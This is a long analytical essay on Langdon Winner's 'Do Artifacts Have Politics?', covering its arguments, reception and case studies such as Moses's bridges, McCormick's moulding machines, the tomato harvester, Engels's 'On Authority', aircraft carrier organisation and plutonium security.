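# Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980)

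## The question the essay asks and the views it opposes

"Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) is an essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner on whether technical things, and not only the people who make and use them, can embody power and authority. An artifact here is any made thing, from a machine part to a road network. The essay first appeared in the Winter 1980 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Winner revised it as a chapter of his book *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986; second edition 2020). The essay has become a standard text in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another.

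Winner gives a qualified yes to the question in his title, but concedes at the start that this answer sounds mistaken. Only people seem to have politics, so anyone who looks for virtue or vice in steel, plastic and transistors seems to overlook the humans who are actually responsible. Blaming the hardware, he writes, "appears even more foolish than blaming the victims". He thinks this objection is sensible but incomplete.

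Winner came to the subject from political theory, and took his degrees in political science at the University of California, Berkeley. Bennett, in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization* (2021), names Sheldon Wolin as the Berkeley teacher who arguably influenced him most. Wolin and his colleagues read the canon of political thought with present problems in mind. Winner does much the same with machines, discussing Plato and Engels alongside reactors and tomato harvesters. He wrote rock criticism for *Rolling Stone* while working on his first ideas about technology, and later spent three decades at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York.

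The *Daedalus* issue, *Modern Technology* (1980), opens with the edited transcript of a conference that its advisers, Winner among them, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1979. One exchange there gives a fair idea of the views he opposed. The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks said that technology opens up options, that a society needs strong values to choose among them, and that technology is disastrous when it enters a culture with weak values. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum agreed, and added that their own culture had weak values. Both men worried about technology, but they located the problem in the society that receives the machine, and neither remark gives a reason to examine how the machine is built.

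### Neutral tools and two kinds of determination

On the most familiar view, tools are neutral. People can use them well or badly, and the user deserves the praise or blame. Winner accepts that use matters, and gives the example of a campaign using television to sell a candidate. But he objects that an inquiry into use starts too late, because someone may have designed a device so that it has consequences "logically and temporally prior to any of its professed uses". The bridges of the New York builder Robert Moses carried cars, and the moulding machines in Cyrus McCormick's Chicago factory made metal castings. Winner argues that both also served purposes that a description of these uses would leave out. His examples also show that the people such a design affects most are often not its users, so judging only whether a device is used well or badly overlooks them.

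Technological determinism, at the other extreme, is the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and then moulds society to fit. Winner calls this naive and gives it little space. He says that people who have not noticed that social and economic forces shape technologies "have not gotten very far".

Winner gives more attention to the view usually offered as a corrective to technological determinism, which he calls the social determination of technology. It holds that the social or economic system around a technology matters, not the technology itself. Winner grants that this has "an obvious wisdom", because it leads people who study "the computer and its social impacts" to ask who built the computer, who paid for it and under what circumstances it was put to use. Taken literally, though, the view implies that technical things do not matter at all. Once investigators have identified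 the power holders behind a technical change, they have nothing left to explain, and the ordinary models of interest groups, bureaucracies or class struggle account for technology as they do for welfare policy or taxation. Winner remarks that this comforts social scientists by confirming their suspicion that the study of technology has nothing distinctive about it.

Even so, Winner describes his own position as "a necessary complement to, rather than a replacement for" the social view, because half of his argument depends on that view. He says that when a technology could have taken several forms, we can understand its consequences only if we know who had the power to influence the form it took. That is a question for ordinary social science. But the social view doesn't explain what the chosen form does afterwards, when the people who chose it have moved on and everyone else has to live with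 it. It also has little to offer on cases where, if Winner is right, no choice of form would have made much difference.

Winner drew on his earlier book, *Autonomous Technology* (1977), for this missing part. The book traced the idea of technology out of control through modern political thought. He argued there that liberal, conservative and socialist writers keep restating what he called a theory of technological politics, in which large technical systems gather momentum and people adapt their ends to the means available.

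*Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026), from the Dutch academic network 4TU.Ethics and Technology, places the essay between social and technological determinism. This is fair, although it makes Winner look more evenly placed than he is. He rejects technological determinism outright and keeps the social view as half of the explanation. But he strengthened his claim about technology when he revised the essay. In 1980 he described scholars' interest, writing that there were good reasons why technology had "taken on a special fascination in its own right" for them. In the 1986 chapter he made a claim about technology itself, writing that there were good reasons to believe it "is politically significant in its own right".

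### What "politics" and "technology" mean in the essay

Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and the activities that take place within those arrangements. This includes a manager's authority over a shop floor and who can get to a public park, as well as governments, parties and elections. The question in the title is therefore more plausible than it would be if it were about whether objects hold opinions. It is about whether a bridge, for example, can be part of an arrangement that gives some people power over others.

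Winner defines technology as "all of modern practical artifice", but he prefers the plural, "technologies", for particular pieces or systems of hardware, small or large. A note sets aside broader meanings, such as "technique" in the work of the French social theorist Jacques Ellul, which covers methods and procedures as well as machines. Winner's usage differs from that of the editor's preface to the *Daedalus* issue, where Stephen Graubard urged readers to think of modern technology as a system with social, cultural and political components rather than as a collection of artifacts. Winner also cares about systems, but the narrower meaning lets him ask whether a piece of hardware brings particular social relations with it, which is hard to ask if the word "technology" already includes those relations.

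Winner distinguishes two ways in which artifacts can be political. In the first, the design or arrangement of a technology settles an issue in a community, though another design could have settled it differently. For example, Winner says Robert Moses had the overpasses on Long Island's parkways built low to discourage buses, which kept away people who had no car. In the second, a technology requires, or is strongly compatible with, a particular kind of political relationship, whatever the details of its design. Winner calls such technologies inherently political. His clearest example is the atom bomb, because he thinks its lethality requires a rigid chain of command under any government.

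Winner thought examples of the first sense "fairly straightforward" and arguments about the second "much more troublesome and closer to the heart of the matter". His readers have tended to emphasize the first, and most people remember the low bridges. He also denied that every technology had to fit wholly into one category. A single transport or communication system may be flexible in some respects and intractable in others, and much of the disagreement over a given technology is about which of its features are flexible.

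### The debate in 1980

Winner opens by showing how many people already held some version of this idea. The classic statement was by Lewis Mumford, the American historian of cities and technology. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), Mumford argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since late neolithic times in the Near East. The authoritarian kind centres on the system and is immensely powerful but unstable. The democratic kind centres on human beings and is weak by comparison, but resourceful and durable. A passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Democratic Technics* describes the democratic kind as small-scale production that rests mainly on human skill and animal energy and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer, even when it uses machines. Mumford's test of democracy was whether what all people have in common ranks above the claims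 of any organisation or group, and he applied it to methods of production as well as to constitutions.

By the late 1970s, opponents of nuclear power had taken up the same idea. In *Rays of Hope* (1977), the environmentalist Denis Hayes argued that a nuclear-powered world would necessarily be more centralised and authoritarian than a solar one. He pointed to toxic by-products, the vulnerability of nuclear plants to error and malice, and their inescapable link with atomic bombs. Winner quotes him as saying that more nuclear facilities "must lead society toward authoritarianism" and that safe reliance on them might be possible only in a totalitarian state. Hayes made a milder claim about solar energy, that dispersed sources are "more compatible" with equity, freedom and pluralism than centralised ones. Winner's essay keeps this difference by distinguishing technologies that require a form of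 politics from those that merely suit it.

Enthusiasts for big technology talked the same way. David Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that brought dams and electric power to a poor region of the American South. He found the promise of democracy in the electricity and phosphate fertilisers that were reaching rural Americans in the 1940s. The historian Daniel Boorstin, writing in 1978, credited television with the power "to disband armies, to cashier presidents" and to create a new kind of democratic world. Winner adds that boosters had at various times said similar things about the factory system, the car, the telephone, radio and the space program.

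Nuclear power is on that list too, as a liberating force, although Hayes expected it to end in a police state. Winner's quotations show that the belief that machines have politics was widespread and had adherents on both sides. They do not show that the belief was true, and the contradictory verdicts on nuclear power are a reason to distrust anyone who simply announces the politics of a machine. Unlike most of the writers he cites, Winner wanted to know what sort of claim such statements make and what it would take to support one.

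### Reception and present standing

In the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor* (2020), Winner recalls that many social scientists at first dismissed his question as a blunder, absurd and perhaps even destructive, when class struggle, parties and elections seemed more urgent. Forty years later, he found stories about political artifacts in discussions of platform algorithms, robotics, artificial intelligence and misinformation, and wrote that his "once bizarre heresy" at times seemed to have become "a weary truism". He also traced the idea back to long before Mumford. In the fifth century BCE, the Spartans demanded the removal of the long walls that joined Athens to its port at Piraeus. The walls threatened to shift the military balance and signalled that Athens was prepared to act alone.

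In 2020, the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) awarded Winner its John Desmond Bernal Prize for career contributions to STS, jointly with the anthropologist Sharon Traweek. In its citation, *Bernal Prize 2020*, 4S calls the essay his most cited article. His university ranks it among the most widely read and cited writings in the field in its announcement, *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize* (2020). Institutions tend to praise the people they honour, but nobody seems to dispute the essay's prominence. In his acceptance statement, Winner recalled the people who had found the whole project "completely nuts". He said that scholars now recognised the insight as valid, even obvious, but that it needed "far more rigorous methodology than I've been able to provide".

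In the prize lecture, published as *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (2021), Winner proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, with a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts. Congress had set up the office in 1972 to advise it on new technologies, and a Republican majority abolished it in 1995. Schraube explains the proposal's fairly direct link to the essay in *Langdon Winner's Theory of Technological Politics* (2021): if innovations resemble acts of legislation, they need public deliberation too.

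The Society for Philosophy and Technology gave Winner a lifetime achievement award in 2023, which prompted a collection of essays on his influence. Springer published the collection, *Arrangements of Power* (Fox and Cressman 2026), in May 2026. Its chapters are by engineers, philosophers, sociologists and STS scholars, and its title comes from Winner's definition of politics.

The opening chapter of *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) is partly a complaint about how people read Winner. The book describes how philosophers of technology turned from grand theories of technology, such as Martin Heidegger's, to the study of particular devices. Winner's essay suited them very well, and researchers have extended it in many ways. Lucas Introna and David Wood applied it to facial recognition software in 2004. Jenny Davis replaced the idea of what a technology "requires"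 with a scale, on which an artifact may demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action, depending on the person. For example, a low bridge allows people in cars to pass but refuses those in buses.

Longo and Coeckelbergh do not object to this work, but they worry that scholars who know only the 1980 essay will keep asking what one device does to one group and neglect how technologies shape the world in which political life becomes possible. They find that larger concern in "Technologies as Forms of Life", the chapter just before the essay in *The Whale and the Reactor*, where Winner argues that telephones, cars and computers become so much a part of daily life that people could hardly imagine living without them. The 2020 preface partly supports them. Winner writes there that it is "now fairly obvious" that material things sometimes reflect political conditions, and that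 this was never his main point. He wanted readers to see artifacts as "constitutional phenomena", which help to make up a political society along with its institutions, ideals and civic practices.

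## Designs that settle a social question

Artifacts political in Winner's first sense are easiest to recognise when someone clearly designed them to settle a social issue. Winner mentions the broad Paris streets that Baron Haussmann built for Louis Napoleon to prevent a repeat of the street fighting of 1848, and the huge plazas that American universities built around 1970 to defuse student demonstrations. He cites no source for either in the 1980 essay. Longo and Coeckelbergh mention a later example from Robert Rosenberger's *Callous Objects* (2017), benches with armrests that stop homeless people from lying down.

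Winner admits that examples like these, and Robert Moses's low bridges, "seem almost conspiratorial". He chose them because deliberate intent makes his point easy to see, but he thinks the point holds without it. His other cases involve progressively less intent, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### McCormick's moulding machines

At Cyrus McCormick's harvesting machinery works in Chicago, skilled moulders shaped the sand moulds for iron castings by hand. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, the founder's son, added pneumatic moulding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000, although they were new and largely untested. Winner attributes the decision to McCormick's fight with the National Union of Iron Molders rather than a wish to save money. He says McCormick saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised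 the union. Unskilled men ran the machines, which produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. The company abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

Winner takes all this from a single page of *A Century of Labor-Management Relations at McCormick and International Harvester* (1967) by the historian Robert Ozanne and adds no research of his own, so the case depends on Ozanne's evidence. Accounts from the 1880s support much of it, though one contradicts it on the castings.

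The anarchist editor Albert Parsons gave the strikers' side in *Victory in the McCormick's Strike* (April 1885). He reported that the company had cut the moulders' pay by 15 per cent in January. The 84 moulders, who earned about $18 a week, walked out when the company broke a promise to restore the old rate. The company found 21 replacements, brought them in by tugboat at night, and fed and housed them inside the factory. Then the rest of the workforce of about 1,600 walked out too, and within a week the company gave in. Parsons does not mention the moulding machines, but his report suggests why McCormick would have wanted them. A few dozen men with a scarce skill, who were hard to replace, had started a strike that closed the whole works.

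The Chicago police captain Michael Schaack wrote in *Anarchy and Anarchists* (1889) that McCormick put in the machines during that same strike, and that ordinary labourers, once they had learned to use them, made more moulds, and more reliable ones, than the hand process did. This contradicts Winner on quality, but Schaack is a poor witness here because he was defending McCormick and partly repeating McCormick's own claims. It is also hard to see why the company got rid of the machines if they were so good. Schaack does agree with Winner that they made skilled labour unnecessary. He counts only fifteen men in the foundry by February 1886, ten old hands and five non-union men, although his count may not cover the same jobs as the 84 in Parsons's report.

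The machines seem to have weakened the moulders' bargaining position before a lockout broke the union. In February 1886 the workers demanded that McCormick dismiss the five non-union men. He refused, locked out some 1,200 people, and reopened on 1 March with three companies of police guarding the road for the strikebreakers. Octane Press's *The Haymarket Affair* also places the new machinery before the lockout. Winner too says that the story makes no sense apart from the police repression of Chicago's labour movement and the Haymarket bombing that May.

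It is also unclear how much of this has to do with design. Moulding machines later spread through American foundries for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Banishing Skill from the Foundry*, published in a socialist magazine, Kennedy (1911) wrote that the moulders' hostility had held the machines back, but that economic forces had made them increasingly profitable. The union eventually declared that it was not opposed to the machines and began admitting their operators. So McCormick's political act was to buy an immature version of the machine during a labour dispute. Without the remark about the "bad element", buying and then removing the machines would look much like a bad investment.

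### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Winner's example from the historian David Noble is more clearly about design. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal parts to shape. To automate one, somebody has to supply the instructions. In a record/playback system, a machinist makes the first part by hand while the machine records the movements on tape, and playing back the tape makes copies. In numerical control, a programmer, usually in an office, works out the movements from the drawing and encodes them on tape as numbers.

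Winner reports that record/playback and numerical control had similar basic electronic and mechanical components, but that the choice between them had crucial consequences "for social struggles on the shop floor". Record/playback requires a skilled machinist for each new program, while numerical control lets the firm give that work to office staff, which reduces the machinist's bargaining power.

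Noble was still doing this research in 1980, and published the full history in *Forces of Production* (1984). He argued that American industry adopted numerical control largely because the Air Force paid for its development and managers wanted control over the work, not because it had proved cheaper. He also found that managers got less control than they had hoped, since they still needed skilled people at the machines to get good parts. There was also a technical reason for the choice. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curves that were very hard to cut by hand, and a recording can only repeat what a machinist has already done. Even so, this example fits the first sense better than the moulding machines do, because two designs were available for much of the same work and the rejected one would have left machinists in a stronger position.

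### The tomato harvester

Researchers at the University of California began developing a mechanical tomato harvester in the late 1940s. It cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and collects it in a single pass, whereas crews of pickers had gone through a field three or four times. Plant breeders developed a tomato tough enough to survive the handling, though Winner says it was also less tasty. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while their total tonnage rose substantially. Winner cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s.

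The tomato harvester cost more than $50,000 and saved $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand. Leaving aside interest and repairs, it had to pick between 7,000 and 10,000 tons to pay for itself. A grower with 10,000 tons a year would recover the price within a year, while one with 500 tons would save at most $3,500 a year and need at least fourteen years. If the estimated saving already allows for the machine's price, the payback is quicker, but the small grower still has fewer tons to spread the price over. Small growers who kept picking by hand had to compete with large ones whose costs had fallen. The pickers were worse off still, because much of the saving came from their wages. Shoppers may have gained from cheaper canned tomatoes, although Winner's figures don't show how much of the saving reached them.

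Winner goes a little too far when he concludes that the machines were "compatible only with a highly concentrated form of tomato growing". A harvester had to pick enough tons to justify its price, but in principle those tons could have come from several small farms that shared or hired a machine. Concentration was the likely result in an industry where growers bought their own equipment. The example still supports the first sense, which only requires that the arrangement could have been different.

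The job losses are uncertain too. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit described below put them at 18,000, little more than half of Winner's figure. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, links the machine's adoption to a labour shortage that threatened California's supply of tomatoes for processing. If growers were already short of pickers, some of the lost jobs might have gone unfilled anyway.

Nobody seems to have planned this outcome. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy in the 1970s, cleared the developers of the machine and the hard tomato of any wish to concentrate the industry. Winner attributes the outcome to decades of agricultural research at public universities that favoured large farm businesses, so that "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". In such cases, he thinks it is equally wrong to say that someone intended to harm others and to treat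 the outcome as an accident.

### The lawsuit against the University of California

When Winner wrote the essay, this explanation was about to be argued in court. In 1979 a group of farm workers and the California Agrarian Action Project, which supported small family farmers, sued the university. They said its research served large growers at the expense of small farmers, workers and consumers. The university replied that accepting the charges would mean giving up all research with practical uses.

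The case took ten years. The Los Angeles Times article *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* (November 1987) reported that only one of the original claims remained. The claims no longer in the case included an allegation that some of the university's regents held interests in firms that benefited from the research. The remaining claim concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, which provides federal money for agricultural research stations. Judge Raymond Marsh ruled that the Act required the university to give "primary consideration" to small family farmers, and gave the university 90 days to plan changes to its programme. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected a very substantial change.

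In May 1989 the Court of Appeals of California reversed the judgment in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*. The court found that the term "small family farmer" does not appear in the Hatch Act or its legislative history, and that Congress had passed a separate law to support research for small farms. The Department of Agriculture, which administers the Act, had approved the university's procedures. The judges added that courts were not the place to debate national farm policy.

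The university won, but according to the appeal ruling, the trial court never made a finding on whether the research had injured small farmers or anyone else. The university reviewed projects at several levels, but the ruling records that it did not claim to have any process for assessing how its research would affect particular groups. This supports Winner's argument, because under such a system research can favour large growers for decades without any reviewer wanting it to, since it is nobody's job to ask who will be able to afford the result.

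### Designs that exclude by neglect

The exclusion of disabled people is the least intentional of Winner's examples. In the 1970s the American disability movement pointed out that many ordinary things, including buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing fixtures, kept disabled people from moving about freely and so from taking part in public life. Winner attributes this to "long-standing neglect" rather than anyone's active intention. He says that once people have raised the issue, justice requires a remedy.

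Tomato growers wanted cheaper harvesting, and some of them gained from the pickers' loss. Hardly anyone gains when a wheelchair user can't get on a bus, except perhaps whoever saved a little money on the bus. Most of the designers probably never noticed that there was an issue, so it is a stretch to say they settled one. But the effect on the wheelchair user is the same whether the designer was hostile or thoughtless, which is why Winner examines artifacts as well as the motives behind them. Intention matters much more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether to rebuild the bus.

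### Two kinds of choice and the comparison with legislation

Winner distinguishes two kinds of decision that can shift power through technology. The first is whether to adopt a technology at all, as in disputes over dams, pesticides, nuclear reactors and supersonic airliners. The second is what features it should have once people have decided to go ahead. After a utility company gets permission to build a power line, for instance, people can still fight over its route and the design of its towers. McCormick's machines mostly involve the first kind of decision, and Noble's machine tools the second. The tomato harvester involves both, because Winner thinks the later addition of electronic sorters changed its effects on wealth and power again.

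Winner argues that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is first introduced. After that, choices "tend to become strongly fixed in material equipment, economic investment, and social habit", and the original flexibility disappears for practical purposes. He therefore compares innovations to legislative acts or the founding of a state, which set up a framework that lasts for generations, and says they deserve the same careful attention.

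Winner's examples suggest that he overstates how final these choices are. McCormick's machines lasted three years, and Winner says that many artifacts were being rebuilt for disabled people as he wrote. Designs seem to become hard to change more often than they become impossible to change. The freedom to choose early on is also hard to use. When researchers started on the harvester in the late 1940s, nobody could have known that some 3,400 growers would be gone by 1973, and by the time the farm workers sued, the industry had already changed.

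The comparison with legislation works well for lasting effects but is weaker on how the decision gets made. Legislators vote in public, voters can remove them, and a later vote can repeal the law. California's tomato pickers had no vote on the harvester, and when they went to court they learned that the law did not oblige the university to consider them. Winner could reply that this is his complaint. The comparison describes how much a design can matter but leaves open who should have a say in it.

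### Software and the problem of the fixed object

Writers who apply Winner's first sense to software mostly keep his reasoning unchanged. Lucas Introna and David Wood, in a 2004 study quoted by Longo and Coeckelbergh, argue that a facial recognition system, like Moses's bridges, "by its very design, includes certain interests and excludes others". Facial recognition differs from a low bridge, which drivers can see, because few people can inspect the software that identifies them.

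Winner tends to describe a design as either shutting people out or letting them in. Jenny Davis's scale, which runs from demanding an action to refusing it, helps with this weakness in the older examples by including degrees in between. A high kerb refuses a wheelchair user, discourages someone with a pram and allows everyone else. The tomato harvester discouraged small growers strongly enough that most left the business, but it did not refuse them, because they could have shared one.

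Longo and Coeckelbergh think that some software does not fit the model at all. They argue that Moses's bridges could have politics in Winner's way only because they stayed in place and affected everyone the same way for decades. An older, rule-based program is similar, since it gives the same output for the same input. But a machine-learning system that selects posts on social media keeps adjusting to new data, including users' reactions. On TikTok, for example, what a person watches changes what the main feed offers them later. According to Longo and Coeckelbergh, nobody has built a settled political arrangement into such a system, because the arrangement keeps changing as people use it.

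This is a real difficulty for the comparison with legislation, which depends on choices becoming fixed, but it is less of a problem for the first sense as a whole. Longo and Coeckelbergh accept that platforms have stable parts, such as their moderation policies and the actions they make available to users. The goal that the system adjusts towards is usually stable too. If a company trains its feed to keep people watching, that goal stays the same while the posts change by the hour, and another company could have chosen a different goal. The choice stays open for longer than in Winner's examples. Moses could not easily have raised his bridges once they were built, whereas a platform's owner, though not its users, can alter the feed at any time.

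## Technologies said to demand a form of authority

Winner's second claim is that adopting certain technologies means adopting a particular form of political life. It is easy to imagine a device similar to a machine tool or a tomato harvester that would have affected people differently. With the technologies Winner has in mind here, neither a redesign nor a change from capitalism to socialism would make much difference, so the important decision is whether to adopt them at all. Mumford and Hayes made claims of this kind, but Winner begins with Friedrich Engels, who argued the case more explicitly in the nineteenth century.

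### Engels, Plato and the single captain

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote the short essay *On Authority* in 1872 to answer anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He defined authority as "the imposition of the will of another upon ours" and asked whether a society with modern industry could do without it. So that his answer would not depend on capitalists, he supposed that a revolution had already removed them and that the workers owned the land and machinery.

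Engels's first example is a cotton mill. The cotton goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and the steam engine sets the hours for everyone. Questions about materials and methods come up all day, and somebody has to make decisions that bind the rest. A railway needs the same discipline to prevent accidents. On a ship in danger, everyone's life depends on instant obedience "to the will of one". He concluded that some authority comes with large-scale production under any social system, and that abolishing it would mean going back to the spinning wheel.

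Winner takes Engels to mean that workers must submit to "the persons in charge of factory operations". But in Engels's mill, the workers agree on the hours among themselves, and then a delegate or, "if possible", a majority vote settles everything else. A committee carrying out majority decisions can run his railway. He calls these arrangements authoritarian because outvoted workers still have to comply, but by that definition any parliament is authoritarian too. The mill and railway examples show that large-scale work needs binding decisions, but not that it needs bosses. Only his ship has a single commander, and Engels mentions obedience to him "in time of danger".

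The ship example goes back to Plato's *Republic*, which uses it as an analogy for government. Sailors must yield to a captain because he understands navigation and they do not, and citizens should likewise yield to rulers who know how to govern. Winner points out that Engels does not need the analogy, because he argues from the technology itself. If Engels is right, every complicated system that a society adopts adds to the case for control from the top.

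Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, seems to expect the opposite. The older workshops tied each worker for life to one small operation. Modern industry keeps changing its methods, so it needs people who can move between tasks, and it "sweeps away by technical means" the old division of labour. Capitalist ownership then brings the division back in a worse form and makes the worker "a living appendage of the machine". Winner sees a serious disagreement between Marx and Engels about what machinery makes possible. The anarchist writer judgesabo, in *Read On Authority*, similarly complains that permanent domination by industry fits badly with a socialism meant to free the worker. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because Marx is asking whether a worker must do one task for life, while Engels is asking whether workers must obey common decisions. A mill could rotate its workers between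 tasks and still require them all to start at six. Marx also says, earlier in *Capital*, that large-scale joint work needs a directing authority, as an orchestra needs a conductor.

Winner takes his modern evidence from the business historian Alfred Chandler. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), Chandler argued that railways required the first administrative hierarchies in American business. Running trains safely over long distances, and maintaining the track, engines and stations, required managers for each territory and more senior managers to coordinate them. In most cases, the traditional family firm could not manage this. This is good evidence that hierarchies did better than family firms, but much weaker evidence about how an elected management would have done, because hardly anyone tried one.

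### Four kinds of claim

Winner sorts such arguments into four kinds using two distinctions. The first is between technologies that require certain social conditions and technologies that are only strongly compatible with them. He uses "require" to mean practical rather than logical necessity, in the way that a car requires wheels to move. The second is between conditions internal to the system's operation and external conditions in the society around it.

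| | Internal to the system | External, in the wider society |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | Atom bomb: a strict chain of command. Engels's mill: common hours and binding decisions | Nuclear power, according to its critics: security measures that reach ordinary citizens |
| **Strongly compatible** | Large factories, refineries and railways, on a cautious reading of Chandler: management from the top | Solar energy, according to its advocates: local control and democracy |

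The atom bomb is the clearest case. Winner says that its internal social system "must be authoritarian; there is no other way", because whoever holds it has to shut out anything that could make its use unpredictable. He adds that democracies must then keep the habits of nuclear command from spreading into the rest of government. The need for strict control is hard to dispute and seems to come with the weapon, but the exact form of control varies between states. The United States has fitted weapons with locks that need a code from higher up, while Britain has relied more on the discipline of its submarine crews.

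Engels's cotton mill, like the atom bomb, is said to require authority. One steam engine drove the machines in every room, so the workers could not keep separate hours. This claim is internal, meaning that it concerns authority within the mill. Winner notes that Engels treated the effect on society at large as a separate question. Part of the requirement later proved to come from steam power. Once factories gave each machine its own electric motor, a shared engine no longer fixed everyone's hours, although the work still needed coordinating.

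Arguments that nuclear power demands authority can concern either the technical system itself or the society around it. The American writer Jerry Mander, whom Winner quotes, held that anyone who accepts nuclear plants also accepts a "techno-scientific-industrial-military elite" to run them, which is mainly a claim about who controls the system. The fear that nuclear power threatens civil liberties is about its effect on the wider society. The claim about solar energy is the weakest because its advocates said only that it suited democracy. They thought communities could understand and manage small local systems better than distant power stations.

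The grid is useful mainly because people treat an argument for one kind of claim as an argument for another. For example, a control room may well need strict discipline, but showing that the country outside needs it too requires a further argument.

### Self-managed factories and aircraft carriers

In 1980, the usual evidence against Chandler came from worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and car assembly teams in Sweden. Winner mentions both and says he cannot settle the matter. Yugoslavia gave factory workers elected councils from 1950 and kept the system for about four decades, so such councils were evidently compatible with modern machinery. But managers and technical specialists tended to dominate them. In Sweden, Volvo opened a plant at Kalmar in 1974 where teams replaced the conventional assembly line, and later one at Uddevalla where small teams built whole cars. Volvo closed both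 plants in the early 1990s, when sales were poor, and researchers have argued ever since over whether Uddevalla was less productive than an assembly line.

The Swedish teams could build cars, but whether the arrangement "worked" depends on how much cost a company will accept for better jobs. Winner thinks that calling an arrangement necessary conceals this kind of judgement.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes work aboard American aircraft carriers. On paper a carrier is a steep hierarchy, and the navy can enforce orders far more severely than a civilian employer can. The researchers expected constant formal orders and salutes, but during flight operations the crew worked as if the organisation were nearly flat. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations in the right circumstances, without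 asking a superior, and would not be punished for being wrong. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing and bargaining across units, and they rarely needed a direct order to break a deadlock.

This is hard to reconcile with the "unquestioningly obedient crew" that Winner attributes to Plato. It is also hard to reconcile with Engels's view, because he thought obedience most necessary in danger, and events on a flight deck can move too fast for anyone to consult the chain of command. Plato's reason for having one captain also looks weaker, since according to Rochlin and colleagues, a carrier is so complex that nobody can know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. The crew makes up for this partly by listening in on one another. As many as a dozen people may check the settings of the gear that stops a landing plane. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings,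 with about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

The carriers still had captains, however. The researchers call rank and hierarchy "the lubricant that makes the informal processes work", and say the navigation bridge keeps to more formal rules. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this kind of research, cautions that the units in the original studies did not necessarily represent the whole organisation, since a carrier's crew also handles weapons, navigation and supplies. Nobody has compared carriers with and without a captain. The studies are compatible with Plato's claim that a ship needs a single captain, but count against his claim that it needs an obedient crew.

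Obedience can also make a ship less safe. APSF (2003), an American patient-safety foundation, cites the submarine USS *Greeneville*, which struck and sank a Japanese fisheries training ship in 2001, killing nine people. Two of the submarine's crew did not question their commander's actions, although their job descriptions required them to.

### Plutonium and civil liberties

Winner's most detailed example of an external requirement is plutonium. Reactors produce it as a by-product, and while it stays in the spent fuel, the intense radiation makes it very hard to steal. In the 1970s many people in the industry expected uranium to run short and proposed extracting the plutonium to use as fuel. Plutonium that thieves could carry away and make into a bomb would then be in regular commercial use. A study excerpted in *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection by the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR,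 concluded that this threat would emerge only if the industry began recycling plutonium or brought in reactors that run on highly enriched uranium.

*Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975) examines the legal consequences of protecting plutonium from theft. The government would want to vet workers in the industry to prevent thefts, and to use informers and wiretaps, possibly without warrants, to discover plots in time. If somebody did steal plutonium, it would want emergency powers of search. Winner quotes Ayres's prediction that the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover it would be overwhelming. Pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive would grow with the stock of plutonium.

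This argument starts from physics and fuel supply, but its later steps, which predict what officials, judges and frightened citizens will accept, are much less certain. Ayres wrote only that the case for infringing rights "will seem compelling", which leaves open whether the infringement would be necessary.

The United States never fully tested the prediction, because President Carter deferred commercial recycling in 1977 and the industry did not take it up afterwards. Even without recycling, federal rules provided for some of the predicted security at nuclear facilities. Diamond (1981), an energy reporter at *Newsday*, listed barriers, surveillance, alarms and "deadly force when necessary" among the measures.

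France, Britain and Japan went on to separate plutonium on a large scale. France has used it in commercial power reactors since 1987. Japan began separating it in 1977 but was slow to use it as reactor fuel, and Britain has mostly stored what it separated. Security inside the industry grew. In 1976 Britain extended the powers of its atomic police, including their power to carry firearms. French gendarmes escort plutonium on the roads, and the state keeps details of the shipments secret. Yet Japan went for decades without a national system of background checks for nuclear workers, partly because of concerns about privacy.

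All three countries kept contested elections and working courts, and France has got most of its electricity from reactors for decades. This is enough to reject Hayes's suggestion that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state, but not to dismiss Ayres, because the emergency that worried Ayres most has not happened. None of the three countries is known to have lost enough plutonium for a bomb. The plutonium economy planned in the 1970s, with large amounts moving between many sites, did not arrive either. Governments have also widened surveillance so much in response to terrorism in general that it is difficult to say how much nuclear materials contributed. On this record, nuclear power seems to require tight security inside the industry and, at most, to risk a loss of liberty outside it.

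### Solar power and the politics of energy

Winner shared solar energy advocates' fears about nuclear power, but he doubted some advocates' belief that solar energy was intrinsically democratic. He thought people might yet "turn this silk purse into a sow's ear", since the results would depend on the particular hardware and on the institutions people built to deliver the energy.

Winner was right to doubt the solar advocates' claim. They assumed that scattering small solar systems widely made far more technical sense than building large central plants. Developers have since built enormous solar farms, which usually generate power more cheaply than rooftop panels do. The same kind of panel can supply a household, a village cooperative or a state power company. Solar power is therefore closer to the flexible technologies that are political in Winner's first sense.

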